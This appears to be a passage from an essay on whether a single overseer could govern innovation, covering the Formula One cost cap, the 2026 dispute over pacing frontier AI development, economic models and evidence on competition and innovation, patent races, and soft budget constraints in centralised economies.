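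A cap on spending avoids some of this difficulty, because the overseer doesn't have to judge each project. Formula One, the top class of international motor racing, has capped team spending since 2021. Before then, the richest teams spent over $400 million a year, several times what the poorest could afford. The sport's governing body, the FIA, set a limit of $145 million per team for 2021 and lowered the base figure to $135 million by 2023, with adjustments for inflation and extra races.

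The limit covers most of the cost of designing, building and developing a car. It excludes marketing, travel, and the pay of drivers and the three highest-paid staff members, and engine makers have a separate cap. A team can divide its money as it likes between, say, a new front wing and better simulation software, as long as the car meets the technical rules. The FIA does judge particular ideas through those rules. In 2020 Mercedes let its drivers change the angle of the front wheels by pushing and pulling the steering wheel, and the FIA banned the system for the following year.

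Teams have remained unequal under the cap, but their ranking has changed. Red Bull won 21 of the 22 races in 2023. McLaren scored no points in the first two races of that season but won the teams' championship in 2024, for the first time since 1998. The cap doesn't fully explain these changes, since the FIA also changed the design rules and gave less successful teams more time for aerodynamic testing. But the results suggest that teams can still overtake one another in the standings when none can win by outspending the rest.

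Formula One teams moved effort to wherever the cost cap didn't apply. The cap exempts the pay of a team's three best-paid employees, so a team can still outbid its rivals for a star designer. Mercedes and Red Bull put engineers to work on racing yachts and road cars, partly to keep people they could no longer afford to employ on Formula One. Teams might have used what they learned on such projects to improve their racing cars, and in 2023 the FIA issued a directive to prevent that.

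Enforcement depended on small details, such as how to count catering costs. After disputes over such items, the FIA found in October 2022 that Red Bull had exceeded the 2021 spending limit by 1.6 per cent. It fined the team $7 million and cut its testing time, but Red Bull's driver had already won the championship ten months earlier.

Formula One is an easy case for an overseer. It has about ten teams with accounts that auditors can check, only one of them can win, and the public loses little if a car is half a second slower. The FIA, which governs the sport, can also correct a bad rule the next season. Even so, the FIA needed an outside check. In 2009 its president, Max Mosley, proposed a £40 million budget cap, and eight teams announced that they would set up their own championship. The FIA dropped the plan within days. A singleton that set a cap too low would not face the threat of a breakaway.

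### The 2026 dispute over pacing AI

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that AI has begun to speed up its own development and that companies must slow down enough for safety work to keep up. He proposes that each company give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. He accepts that some of this coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support.

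Amodei doesn't want to end the race between companies, and thinks part of it does good. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. After a few recruits have done so, he says, the other companies usually become much more interested in that practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". It depends on staff being able to choose between employers. Amodei admits that it works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

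The hardest limit to set is on using AI to improve AI. Companies have long used models for routine jobs such as writing data-filtering code. At the other extreme, a future model might build its successor without any human understanding or involvement. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes Amodei's proposal for a boundary between the two. A company would be barred from using a significantly more capable new model to enhance later ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend that period substantially.

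Like the cap in Formula One, a waiting period spares the overseer from judging each experiment, but it invites similar evasions. A company might release many models, each only slightly better than the last, or use the wait to plan experiments for the new model to run afterward. An agency would have to decide what counted as "significantly" more capable and which research was really about safety. Anthropic already has to make the second distinction. According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), the company has adopted its own 14-day wait, during which staff can still use the new model for safety and security work, and has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

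Häggström, who thinks that the companies should stop, finds a 14-day wait absurdly short. He calculates that if six more generations of models separated the world from losing control of AI, the waits would add up to 84 days. Amodei wants the longer wait to bind everyone, and Häggström objects that Anthropic won't adopt it without guarantees that its competitors will do the same. In the contest model, a rival that limits only itself mostly improves the others' chances, which explains Anthropic's reluctance. Häggström answers that a company on course to destroy the world should hold back regardless of what the others do.

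Other critics object to who is setting the limits. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but notes that Amodei's company is winning the race it wants to slow. Amodei says coordinated pacing would let companies take time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage, but that is unlikely to reassure a company trying to catch up.

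On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. According to *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (Fortune, 2026), they allege that the companies made an illegal agreement six days earlier, when leaders of OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI publicly supported Amodei's essay. They argue that subscriptions are worth less if AI progresses more slowly than it would under competition. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to let companies discuss safety, while Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said that they need not wait for one. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, *Washington Monthly*, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

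Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for regulation. They object to "collective restraint" that the companies arrange among themselves. As evidence that the coordination began earlier, the complaint cites a July statement in which senior AI employees described intense pressure not to slow down alone. An economist could cite the same statement as evidence of a destructive race.

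Antitrust law rightly discourages companies from agreeing to compete less, since they usually do so to raise prices or avoid effort and can nearly always offer a public-spirited explanation. A public authority has less to gain from a slowdown, which is a point in favour of an overseer. But an authority that could settle the question may also refuse to act, as President Trump did when he rejected the calls for regulation and spoke of a "conspiracy".

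A singleton could impose the wait on everyone without needing a waiver. It would still have to learn whether 60 days was too short or 90 too long. With a less dangerous technology, it could try different limits in different regions and compare the results. But if one uncontrolled system could harm the whole world, the singleton couldn't safely leave any region without a limit for comparison.

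## Does innovation need many independent rivals?

Most inventions are less dangerous than advanced AI, so an overseer could leave them to competing firms. It would still have to decide how many firms to let in and how fiercely they should compete. The economist Joseph Schumpeter doubted that more competition was always better, and argued in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) that large firms with some power over prices had become the main source of progress. A firm in a perfectly competitive industry sells at cost, so it has no profits to spend on research, and its rivals soon copy whatever it invents. A large firm can pay for a laboratory and expect to earn the money back before rivals copy its inventions.

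Schumpeter also expected invention to become routine work for trained specialists, which was one reason he thought socialism could function. But the large firms he admired were never safe, because new products and methods kept ruining established businesses, a process he called "creative destruction". He wrote that this kind of competition "disciplines before it attacks". His argument gives much less support to a monopoly that a government protects from newcomers than to big firms that someone might displace.

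### The threat of entry

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, examined a monopolist that is safe from rivals and found the replacement effect: such a monopolist gains less from an invention because the new profits replace ones it already earns. Suppose customers buy 100 − p units of a product at price p, each unit costs 60 to make, and an invention would cut that cost to 50. If many firms compete, they charge 60 and sell 40 units. An outside inventor can charge them a royalty of 10 a unit without changing the price, and earn 400. A monopolist would already be charging 80, selling 20 units and earning 400. With the invention, it would do best to charge 75, sell 25 units and earn 625, so it would gain only 225.

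A secure monopolist's handicap relative to an outside inventor is proportionally largest for small improvements. For a big invention that cut the cost to 10, the outsider would earn 2,025 and the monopolist would gain 1,625. This result applies to cheaper ways of making the same thing, and *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that it can reverse for new products. A monopolist can sell the old and new versions side by side without a price war, so it may gain more from a better version than a newcomer that has to compete with the old one.

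Both the monopolist and the outside inventor have less incentive to invent than the public would like. At a price of 50, the first invention would be worth 450 to customers, more than anyone could earn from it. An overseer that counted customers' gains as its own would therefore have a stronger incentive than either. The replacement effect discourages a monopolist that wants profit, but it need not affect a benevolent singleton. It could still arise among the singleton's agencies if their budgets and reputations depended on the programmes they already ran.

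In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery replied to Arrow that a monopolist facing a threat of entry may try harder to innovate than any newcomer. For example, a monopolist might earn 60 now and 100 if it innovates, a gain of 40 when nobody can enter. If a newcomer can enter and innovates instead, the newcomer earns 50 and the monopolist's profit drops to 20. The monopolist now has 80 at stake, the difference between 100 and 20, while the newcomer has only 50, so the monopolist will outbid it for the patent. The monopolist has more at stake because the two firms would earn 70 between them if they competed, less than the 100 that one firm could earn alone.

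In this industry, the threat of entry encourages the firm to innovate even though nobody enters. Closing the market would cut the firm's incentive to innovate by half. An official might not foresee this harm, because the firm innovates steadily without any rivals.

The threat of competition can also lead a monopolist to buy an invention and leave it unused. Suppose a new product would add nothing to the monopolist's profit of 60, but a newcomer could earn 30 from it and reduce the monopolist's profit to 20. The monopolist would pay up to 40 for the patent, even if it never used it. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, adds that the monopolist's victory depends on an unstated assumption that nobody can resell a patent. If firms can resell patents, a newcomer that is better at research always wins the race and can then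 sell the patent to whoever values it most. The better researcher then does the research, but customers may still face a monopolist.

Arrow's definition of monopoly already allowed for much of this. He used the word to mean barriers to entry, and classed a firm that held its market only until someone else invented something better as closer to competition. By that definition, an industry with one firm and free entry could be more competitive than one with five firms and a licensing office that admits no others.

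### Neck and neck, or one step behind

*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) presents a model in which competition can either encourage or discourage research. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, two of its five authors, shared half of the 2025 economics prize for their theory of growth through creative destruction (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2025*).

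Each industry in the model has two firms. They either have the same technology, which makes them neck and neck, or one is a step ahead. A leader undercuts the laggard and takes all the profit. Neck-and-neck firms earn nothing if they compete freely on price, and half a leader's profit each if they collude completely. The model measures competition by how little these firms collude.

More competition makes neck-and-neck firms do more research, because it reduces what they earn now but not what they would earn by pulling ahead. It makes laggards do less, because a successful innovation would only make a laggard the leader's equal, and equals earn less when they compete harder. Leaders do no research, because in the model the laggard automatically copies the leader's previous step whenever the leader takes another, so innovating would not extend the leader's lead.

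Competition also changes how many industries are in each condition. When competition is weak, neck-and-neck firms have little reason to try to get ahead. They stay level for a long time, so most industries are the kind in which more competition would increase innovation. When competition is fierce, one firm soon pulls ahead, and most industries end up with a leader that makes little effort to innovate and a laggard discouraged from trying to catch up. Total innovation can therefore rise with competition at first and then fall, in an inverted U.

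In these equations, π is a leader's profit, h is the rate at which a laggard catches up by copying without doing research, and Δ is the degree of competition, which runs from 0.5 under full collusion to 1 under no collusion. Each neck-and-neck firm innovates at the rate n = √(h² + 2Δπ) − h, while a laggard's own research succeeds at the rate √(h² + n² + 2π) − h − n. If π is 0.5, which means that each step doubles productivity, and h is 0.3, moving from full collusion to no collusion raises a neck-and-neck firm's rate from 0.47 to 0.74. The rate at which laggards catch up, including by copying, falls from 0.68 to 0.54. The share of industries with a leader and a laggard grows from 58 to 73 per cent.

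Total innovation in this example starts at 0.785, peaks at 0.804 and ends at 0.790. Innovation is only about 2 per cent higher at the best degree of competition than at the worst, so an overseer that missed the peak would lose little. Other values of π and h would give other shapes, including curves that only rise or only fall. The model always has two firms in each industry, so it cannot show whether five rivals are better than two.

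Aghion and colleagues found a much steeper curve in British data. They followed 311 companies listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994, which gave 354 combinations of industry and year. They measured innovation by counting patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited. They measured competition as 1 minus the profit margin, after subtracting the cost of capital from profit. Innovation peaked close to the median industry's score of 0.95, which means a margin of about 5 per cent of sales. Their estimates imply that an industry with a 10 per cent margin would produce about 36 per cent fewer patents than one at the peak, and an industry with no margin about 44 per cent fewer.

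Innovation can affect competition as well as the reverse, since a successful inventor may drive out its rivals. The economists therefore used policy changes that had little to do with how inventive an industry was: the privatisations of the Thatcher years, the European single market, and orders from Britain's monopolies commission. The curve kept its shape under this test. The data also supported the predictions that more competitive industries would have wider gaps between leaders and followers, and that the curve would be steeper where firms were neck and neck.

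The statistician Andrew Gelman was suspicious of the method because a quadratic curve that rises ever more slowly must eventually turn down, whether or not the data do. In *Reanalysis of that Nobel prizewinning study of patents and innovation* (2025), he fitted two joined lines that could slope either way, and all 4,000 of his simulated curves still turned down. In *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"* (2025), he warns that the result holds only if the curve has the same shape in every industry. He also doubts that patent counts measure innovation well; the furniture industry, for instance, had surprisingly many patents.

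### Different countries, different curves

Researchers looking for the same pattern in the United States found conflicting results. Hashmi (2013), in *Competition and Innovation*, used exchange rates to isolate changes in competition among listed manufacturers, and found that more competition was associated with slightly fewer patents. Correa and Ornaghi (2014), in *Competition & Innovation*, followed US manufacturing industries for over two decades and found that technology advanced faster in the more competitive ones, as measured by both patents and productivity.

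Hashmi suggests that British firms were more neck and neck than American firms, and finds some support for this in the data. If so, Britain had more firms innovating to escape competition, while America had more laggards that competition would discourage. He says differences in the data and samples might also explain why the British and American results differ.

Foreign competition has had mixed effects too. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Foreign Competition and Domestic Innovation*, found that imports from China reduced American manufacturers' sales, profits, research spending and patents. The economist Manho Kang studied South Korean firms and found that they did not innovate more when China exported more to South Korea. But their patent applications and product quality rose when China exported more to other countries where they also sold, according to Georgia Tech's *Export Competition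 Increases Innovation* (2025). This may be because exporters tend to be a country's stronger firms, which have a better chance of escaping competition by innovating.

Studying individual projects avoids lumping a whole industry together. When the US drug regulator gives a promising medicine its "breakthrough therapy" label, one company suddenly moves ahead. In *Competition and Innovation Revisited*, Garfinkel and Hammoudeh (2024) tracked how rival projects responded and found an inverted-U relationship between the response and how competitive the market had been before the award. The shape of the curve changed depending on whether a rival project already used one of the same technologies as the winning drug, which they treat as a sign that the project was close to the frontier.

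There is good evidence for each half of the mechanism separately. In two laboratory experiments listed by the Innovation Growth Lab, neck-and-neck players invested significantly more in research when competition increased. *Competition and the value of innovation* (2025) compared patents that companies received just before and just after two of their rivals announced a merger. Patents granted after the announcement were worth 2.8 per cent more on average. Competition does reduce the reward for inventing, as Schumpeter thought, but the effect was modest. A firm's incentive also depends on how much it would earn without the invention.

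Few of these studies count rivals, but *Competition and firms' innovation outcomes* (Majeed, Zakariyya and colleagues, 2026), an Australian Treasury note, does. It uses a survey in which firms reported how many competitors they had and whether they had introduced a new or improved product, process, marketing method or way of organising work. Firms with five or more competitors were 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to have introduced one than firms with none.

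The Treasury economists also used a second measure, based on where employees work, which covers much larger numbers of competitors. Innovation declined only when a firm had a great many local competitors, and mainly among firms with fewer than 200 employees. These are correlations, and a firm counts as innovative whether it improves its bookkeeping or invents a drug. Still, most of the benefit seems to come from the first few competitors. Around two in five Australian firms have fewer than five competitors, and one in seven has none.

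### What happened to Bell's patents

Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly AT&T, may be the best evidence for Schumpeter's view. It developed the transistor in 1947 and the solar cell in 1954. In 1950 it employed 6,000 people, including four future Nobel laureates in physics. AT&T's companies, known together as the Bell System, owned or controlled 98 per cent of the country's long-distance telephone facilities. They bought their equipment from another AT&T subsidiary, Western Electric, which made more than 90 per cent of the telephone equipment in the United States.

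In 1949 the government sued to break up this arrangement. The Department of Defense considered Bell vital to national security and lobbied against a break-up. The 1956 settlement, called a consent decree, left the company whole, but Bell had to license all its existing patents without charge and stay out of every industry except telecommunications.

Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, studied how others used the 7,820 patents that became free, which made up 1.3 per cent of all unexpired US patents. They counted how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's, using similar patents from other owners as a comparison. In the first five years, these citations rose by 17 per cent, or about 1,000. The rise was 32 per cent among start-ups and individual inventors, but only about 6 per cent among large, old companies. Bell built less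 on its own earlier work, but this decline was smaller than the increase elsewhere. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, credited the lawsuit with allowing an independent semiconductor industry to get started.

Citations measure invention only indirectly, but total patenting shows a similar pattern. It grew 25 per cent more in the affected fields than in technologically similar ones over the same five years, and continued to grow.

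Follow-on innovation did not rise in telecommunications equipment, the market the lawsuit was meant to open. About 42 per cent of Bell's patents were in this field, and anyone could now use them. But Bell's telephone companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so a start-up that built a better telephone could have nobody to sell it to. In the version published in 2020, Watzinger and colleagues report a lasting increase in innovation, again only outside telecommunications.

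An overseer could easily repeat the successful part by ordering a dominant firm to share what it knows. Doing this regularly would be riskier, because firms that expected to give away every future patent would have less reason to invent. Bell lost little because it had no business in the industries where newcomers used its patents, and the decree covered inventions it had already made.

The failure in telecommunications is more worrying for a singleton. A newcomer needed customers as well as knowledge, and Bell was the main customer. An overseer that bought most of a society's medicines, weapons or computers would be in Bell's position, but there would be no higher authority to sue it. The Department of Defense protected Bell because it relied on the company's work, even though it had no commercial interest in telephones.

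### Nine teams where three would do

Patent races are the best economic argument for a coordinator. Glenn Loury in 1979, and Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz in 1980, studied races in which the first firm to make a discovery takes the whole reward. Each firm counts the patent as its gain, even when a rival would have made the same discovery soon afterwards. The public gains only the time saved or the extra chance of success. So too many firms may enter, and each may spend too much.

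Suppose a discovery is worth 100, all of which goes to the patent holder. Each team costs 10 and has an even chance of success, and if several succeed, one of them gets the patent at random. Nine teams will enter, because each can still expect to earn about 11, which covers its cost. Yet the fourth team raises the overall chance of a discovery by only 6 percentage points, which is worth about 6, less than the team costs. Three teams would have an 87.5 per cent chance of making the discovery and leave an expected net gain of 57.5, while nine would raise the chance to 99.8 per cent but reduce the net gain to 9.8.

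A coordinator in no hurry could do better by running one team at a time and stopping at the first success. On average it would pay for two teams and keep 80. Rival firms can't take turns like this, because whoever waited would probably lose the patent.

They may also patent too soon. Hopenhayn and Squintani model firms that could improve an idea by working on it longer but fear that a rival will patent first. In their model, weaker patent rights could raise welfare by 46 per cent over the present system, because firms would wait. This is a theoretical estimate, not the measured effect of a real policy, but it suggests that the waste in a race can go well beyond paying several teams to do the same job.

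How much duplication a race involves depends on the kind of research. In Loury's model, past work doesn't affect a firm's present chance of discovery, so nobody can pull ahead. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* contrasts this with races in which progress accumulates predictably. In those races, even a tiny lead can make the follower give up, and the leader can then slow to a monopolist's pace. An overseer that cut the number of teams would help in the first kind of race, which has too many competitors, but not in the second, where only one remains.

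Arrow had a further argument for central coordination. Early in a project nobody knows which approach will work, so it makes sense to begin with many different studies and drop the less promising ones as results arrive. Each decision should draw on everything the teams have learned. Competing firms keep their results secret, including their dead ends, so they repeat one another's failures. Arrow concluded that a government or another body that did not have to make a profit should finance research. In his ideal arrangement, inventors' rewards would be entirely separate from what users paid. A prize could achieve this.

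But a coordinator can also pay for too few teams. Suppose each team has a 10 per cent chance of success, and the discovery is worth 1,000 to the public, of which the patent holder keeps 100. At most one firm would enter, since it could expect only to break even, but the public would gain from paying for 22 teams. A coordinator that kept the three-team limit from the first example would permit far too few.

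Charles Hitch of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, described the danger in a comment printed with Arrow's paper. Before the Second World War, aircraft companies that wanted an Army contract built prototypes with their own money, and the Army compared the prototypes in flight. Later, when developing an aircraft or missile could cost $500 million to $2 billion, the Air Force usually chose a winner from drawings and paid to develop only that design.

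Companies promised too much, and the Air Force tended to favour the most optimistic proposal. Once it had chosen, it had nothing to compare the work with, so it supervised the company much more closely. Hitch thought the inefficiency was serious, though he accepted that paying for several full designs might be impossible. For a few very important programmes, such as the Atlas and Titan missiles, the Air Force did pay for two.

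### Aiming for the middle

If the inverted U is right, an overseer could look for a level of competition between monopoly and free competition. The rules it controls seem to matter. *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026) argues that whether a leader's extra research discourages the firm behind depends on factors such as the strength of patents, how easily a product can be taken apart and copied, and how far knowledge spreads. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, easier copying keeps more industries neck and neck and raises the peak of the inverted U.

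Governments already try to influence how much firms compete. *Competition Laws and Corporate Innovation* finds that, among firms in 68 countries from 1991 to 2015, stricter competition laws were associated with more patents, more citations to those patents and more exploratory research. Countries with stricter laws may differ in other ways that explain the result. The finding is still encouraging for defenders of a singleton, because it concerns rivalry that an authority protects.

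The middle would be hard to find. The curve peaks in British data, slopes gently down in one set of American data and rises in another, and in Australia it turns down mainly for smaller firms. Economists could trace these curves only because industries and countries had different amounts of competition. A singleton would therefore have to keep some industries away from its best estimate of the peak on purpose, and it would lose some innovation if the estimate was right.

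A deeper problem with treating the peak as a setting is that all these studies come from economies where firms could usually enter a market without persuading an overseer that they were needed. A British industry with a 10 per cent margin had few effective rivals at the time, but foreign companies and new firms could still move in, and the margin was partly a result of what they did or might do. An overseer could license two firms, cap their margins at 5 per cent and match the British peak exactly. But if nobody else could enter, neither firm would have to fear a third, and if the two colluded, they would be in the position of the monopolist with 40 at stake instead of 80.

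So innovation seems to need fewer rivals than Hanson's or Mill's arguments might suggest, but more openness than a licensing system would provide. Two firms may be enough to keep each other working if they are close in ability and don't collude, and Australian firms were already more innovative with a handful of competitors. But an overseer can't safely reduce the number of people who might enter. It could let anyone enter an ordinary industry without asking. For inventions that might be dangerous, someone would have to examine each newcomer's product first. An examiner who relied on the existing firm, as the Department of Defense relied on Bell, would have a reason to find the newcomer unsafe.

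## Can a benevolent overseer let losing projects fail?

An overseer that let anyone enter an industry would also have to let most entrants fail. Markets do this by themselves, but if one authority controls all the funding, somebody has to turn down each failing project, often when a little more money would be enough to finish it.

The Hungarian economist János Kornai began writing about this problem in 1976, drawing on the behaviour of state firms under socialism. When such a firm lost money, the state covered the loss with a subsidy, a tax concession, cheap credit or a higher official price. Managers who expected this had little reason to cut costs, and Kornai said their firms had a soft budget constraint. His later survey, *The Soft Budget Constraint* (2014), explains that the problem develops once firms come to expect rescues, and that isolated rescues do not create it. Kornai also finds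 the problem in many organisations outside socialism.

Authorities often rescue failing banks. Maskin and Xu (2001), in *Soft Budget Constraint Theories*, cite a sample of 104 failing banks, of which 73 were rescued. Rescues were much more widespread in the centralised economies of Eastern Europe, where governments had promised full employment and equality, so closing a factory was embarrassing. Maskin (1996), in *Theories of the soft budget-constraint*, looks for an economic explanation that would hold even without socialist ideology. If there is one, it could apply to a singleton with quite different beliefs.

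### Why a single lender keeps paying

*Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) provides such an explanation. In its model, a founder asks a lender to fund a project. Fast projects take one period to finish and slow ones take two, and each period costs 1. The founder knows which kind the project is, but the lender finds out only after paying for the first period. Only fast projects are profitable, and slow ones return nothing if they stop halfway.

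Suppose a finished slow project pays either 2.5 or nothing. If the lender supervises it closely, which costs 0.6, it has an 80 per cent chance of paying, so the expected return is 2, or 1.4 after that cost. Without supervision, the chance is 36 per cent and the expected return is 0.9.

A single lender that holds all the capital has already spent an unrecoverable 1 on a project when it discovers that the project is slow. If it stops, it loses that 1. If it spends another 1, it gets back 1.4 and loses only 0.6 overall, so it continues. This follows the textbook advice to ignore costs that can't be recovered, and the lender isn't throwing good money after bad, because the second 1 brings back 1.4.

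Founders can work this out too. Suppose a founder gains 0.4 from finishing a slow project, in pay, skills and reputation, but loses 0.1 if the lender stops it. The founder will apply for money only if they expect the lender to continue. The lender's sensible decision to keep funding a project halfway through therefore attracts projects that it would never have wanted to start.

Suppose that the original lender has only 1 to lend, so the founder of a slow project must find a new lender for the second period. The new lender can't see how closely the original one supervised the project. If it believed the supervision was close, it would ask for 1.25 out of the 2.5, because an 80 per cent chance of 1.25 is worth the 1 it puts in. That would leave the original lender with 1.25 if the project paid. Close supervision would then earn the original lender 0.4 after costs, less than the 0.45 it would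 earn from neglect.

The original lender would therefore neglect the project, and the new lender knows this. A neglected project returns 0.9 on average, which is not enough to repay 1, so the new lender refuses and the project stops. Founders of slow projects expect this and don't apply. Divided lenders end up with fewer slow projects than a single lender because they are worse at finishing them.

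Dewatripont and Maskin find that dividing lenders helps only when finishing a slow project is worth its cost to a single lender but not to divided ones. If the project returned 1.8 to a single lender and 1.2 to divided ones, both systems would finish it, and if it returned 0.8 and 0.5, neither would. Dewatripont and Maskin also point out that the money a lender has available matters, not the lender's size. On this account, a central authority has trouble refusing because it is "too liquid", and may even be able to print money to rescue a project. A singleton would have the same trouble, since it would have more money available than any lender in history.

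Before spending anything, a lender might try to pay founders of slow projects to withdraw. A payment slightly above 0.4 would be enough, and the lender would save 0.6. Founders of fast projects would refuse if they expected to gain more by going ahead. Dewatripont and Maskin answer that such an offer could also attract people with hopeless projects, whom the lender would otherwise usually catch in time. Threatening founders with prison might not work either, because the lender may need them to finish the work.

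### Why benevolence makes refusal harder

So far the lender has cared only about its own money. A benevolent overseer would also count the founder's gain of 0.4. Even if it could not supervise a slow project properly, spending another 1 would return 0.9 and give the founder 0.4, for a total of 1.3. So it would finish a project that divided lenders would stop, although the whole project cost 2 and produced only 1.3.

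Economists often assume that a central planner pursues everyone's welfare, but Dewatripont and Maskin show that in this model the assumption makes the inefficiency worse. Maskin and Xu extend the point to a government that cares about jobs. An overseer that takes more people into account will find more reasons to continue a losing project.

Giving staff a say can also keep losing projects going. Maskin and Xu describe a model by David Li in which a project continues if either the bank or the enterprise wants it to. A bank that expected only 0.9 back from investing a further 1 would pay the founder up to 0.1 to agree to stop. But the founder is 0.5 better off finishing than stopping, so the bank can't offer enough, and the project continues. A democratic singleton that gave workers a veto over closures could have this problem even if its officials were strict.

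A far-sighted overseer might refuse rescues to discourage slow projects from applying, but a benevolent one has less to gain from this than a profit-seeking lender. The lender gives up 0.4 by refusing a rescue and saves 0.6 for each slow project it deters, so refusing is worthwhile if it deters just one. For society, finishing the project takes another 1 and brings 1.4 plus the founder's 0.4, while stopping it leaves the founder with a loss of 0.1, so society loses 0.9 from a refusal. A slow project that runs from start to finish loses society only 0.2 once the founder's gain is included, so a refusal would have to deter five later projects to be worthwhile.

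Five is not many for an authority that might fund projects for centuries. Maskin concedes that a reputation for toughness might deter weak projects, and that the models simply assume it doesn't. This is a serious gap in the case against a singleton. Governments also sometimes stop expensive projects. In 1993 the US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas, after spending about $2 billion on it.

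Congress, however, faced voters who objected to the cost, and it had many other demands on the money. An overseer would have to refuse help to people it could see in order to avoid spending on projects that, because of the refusal, nobody would ever propose. The difficulty would disappear if it could commit in advance to refusing, but no higher authority exists to hold a singleton to a promise.

### Competing for customers while sharing a funder

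Maskin and Xu conclude that making state firms compete for customers does not solve the problem while the central financial system remains. If several state steelworks sold to the same customers, the overseer could see which did best. But the worst would still go to the same treasury for help, and the treasury would still have to choose between losing 1 and losing 0.6. On their account, this is why market socialism would not work, and it helps explain the failure of Hungary's reforms before the fall of communism.

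Competition among producers cures a different kind of soft budget constraint. In a model by Ilya Segal, which Maskin also discusses, a monopolist deliberately stays inefficient to win a subsidy. Suppose it would earn 10 if it modernised and lose 5 if it didn't, but its output would still be worth 40 to the public. The government would pay up to 40 to keep it running. If the monopolist can bargain for half of that, it gets a subsidy of 20 and keeps 15 after covering its loss, so it has no reason to modernise.

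If there are twenty producers and the public needs only three, a firm that refuses to modernise is relying on the government to choose it over at least seventeen others. It would do better to modernise and be sure of a profit. But this solution requires far more firms than the public needs, and an overseer keen to avoid duplication might not allow them.

Centralised economies would therefore need both kinds of reform. If an overseer opened every industry to competition but kept control of the money, firms could no longer threaten it with a shortage of steel, but the overseer would still want to finish whatever it had started.

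### Screening ideas in advance

An overseer that can't stop projects later has a strong reason to choose them carefully at the start. Qian and Xu (1998) study the effects of screening research projects this way in *Innovation and Bureaucracy under Soft and Hard Budget Constraints*. The difficulty is that it is at first "too early to know" whether an idea is good and later "too late to stop" it, as they put it in an earlier version of the paper (1992).

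Suppose an idea costs 1 to research and 3 to develop, and on average produces something worth 6. Half of all ideas turn out to need another 4. These cost 8 in total and so lose 2, but a funder that has already spent 4 will spend 4 more to get 6. The inventor learns which kind of idea it is after the research stage. If inventors know that the funder will stop costly projects, they abandon them after research, having spent only 1.

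If half of 100 ideas are good, a funder that can stop failing projects gains 100 on the good ideas and loses 50 on the bad ones, for a net gain of 50. A funder that can't stop them gains the same on the good ideas but loses 100 on the bad ones, so it breaks even. The second funder could pay a committee 0.2 per idea to screen them first. If the committee judges 90% of the ideas correctly, it approves 45 good ones and 5 bad ones, and the funder's net gain is 60. If it judges only 60% correctly, it approves 30 good ones and 20 bad ones, and the funder breaks even again.

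A committee works well when its members understand the science. A funder that could stop projects might use one too, and would gain 65 with the better committee. With the worse one it would gain only 20, so it would skip the committee and try all the ideas. The funder that can't stop projects also turns away 20 good ideas when its committee is poor, and never learns how they would have turned out.

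Qian and Xu add that screening delays innovation and may reduce the number of projects that run in parallel, especially when the projects are uncertain. The damage is greatest when little is known beforehand and early research is cheap, because a funder that can stop projects can then learn a lot for little money. They use this to explain why centralised economies did badly in computers but not in nuclear technology or aerospace. According to Maskin and Xu, engineers already understood the relevant physics when the Soviet Union began its aerospace work, whereas computer science was still new when Soviet engineers built their first computers.

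The contrast fits the theory, but the Soviet Union also had a rival to learn from. After August 1945, its leaders knew that an atomic bomb would work, and spies had supplied many details of the American design. A Soviet committee could judge such a project well partly because another country had already tried it. A singleton would have no rival to learn from, so its committees might know less than Soviet committees did.

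Centralised economies had another, cruder way to discourage weak projects. In a model by Yingyi Qian that Maskin and Xu describe, the state sets prices too low, which creates shortages. A failing firm may then be rescued but find nothing to buy with the money, so founders of weak projects are less likely to apply. Consumers have to queue for the same goods, but they may still be better off than if they had to compete for them with many failing firms.

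### Eighty-six out of eighty-seven

Kornai thought these differences had enormous effects over time. He listed 87 revolutionary innovations made since the founding of the Soviet Union and found that 86 came from capitalist economies. In *Disruptive Innovation and R&D Ownership Structures of the Firm*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2020) develop a theory to explain this count.

The list is weaker evidence than it looks. Kornai chose the 87 to illustrate what a breakthrough is, so they are not an impartial sample. In his 2010 paper *Innovation and Dynamism*, he limits the claim to civilian products and accepts that socialist countries could develop new military ones. That leaves out the fields where the Soviet Union put its best engineers. Capitalist countries were also richer and did more research.

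Wealth alone is unlikely to explain such a lopsided result. If socialist countries had done only an eighth of the world's research, an impartial list of 87 would include about eleven of their inventions. It is harder to know which feature of socialism was responsible. Besides soft budgets, Kornai pointed to small rewards for inventors, government control over what they worked on, and very little competition between firms. A singleton could pay inventors well and let them choose their own projects, but we can't tell from the count how much difference that would make.

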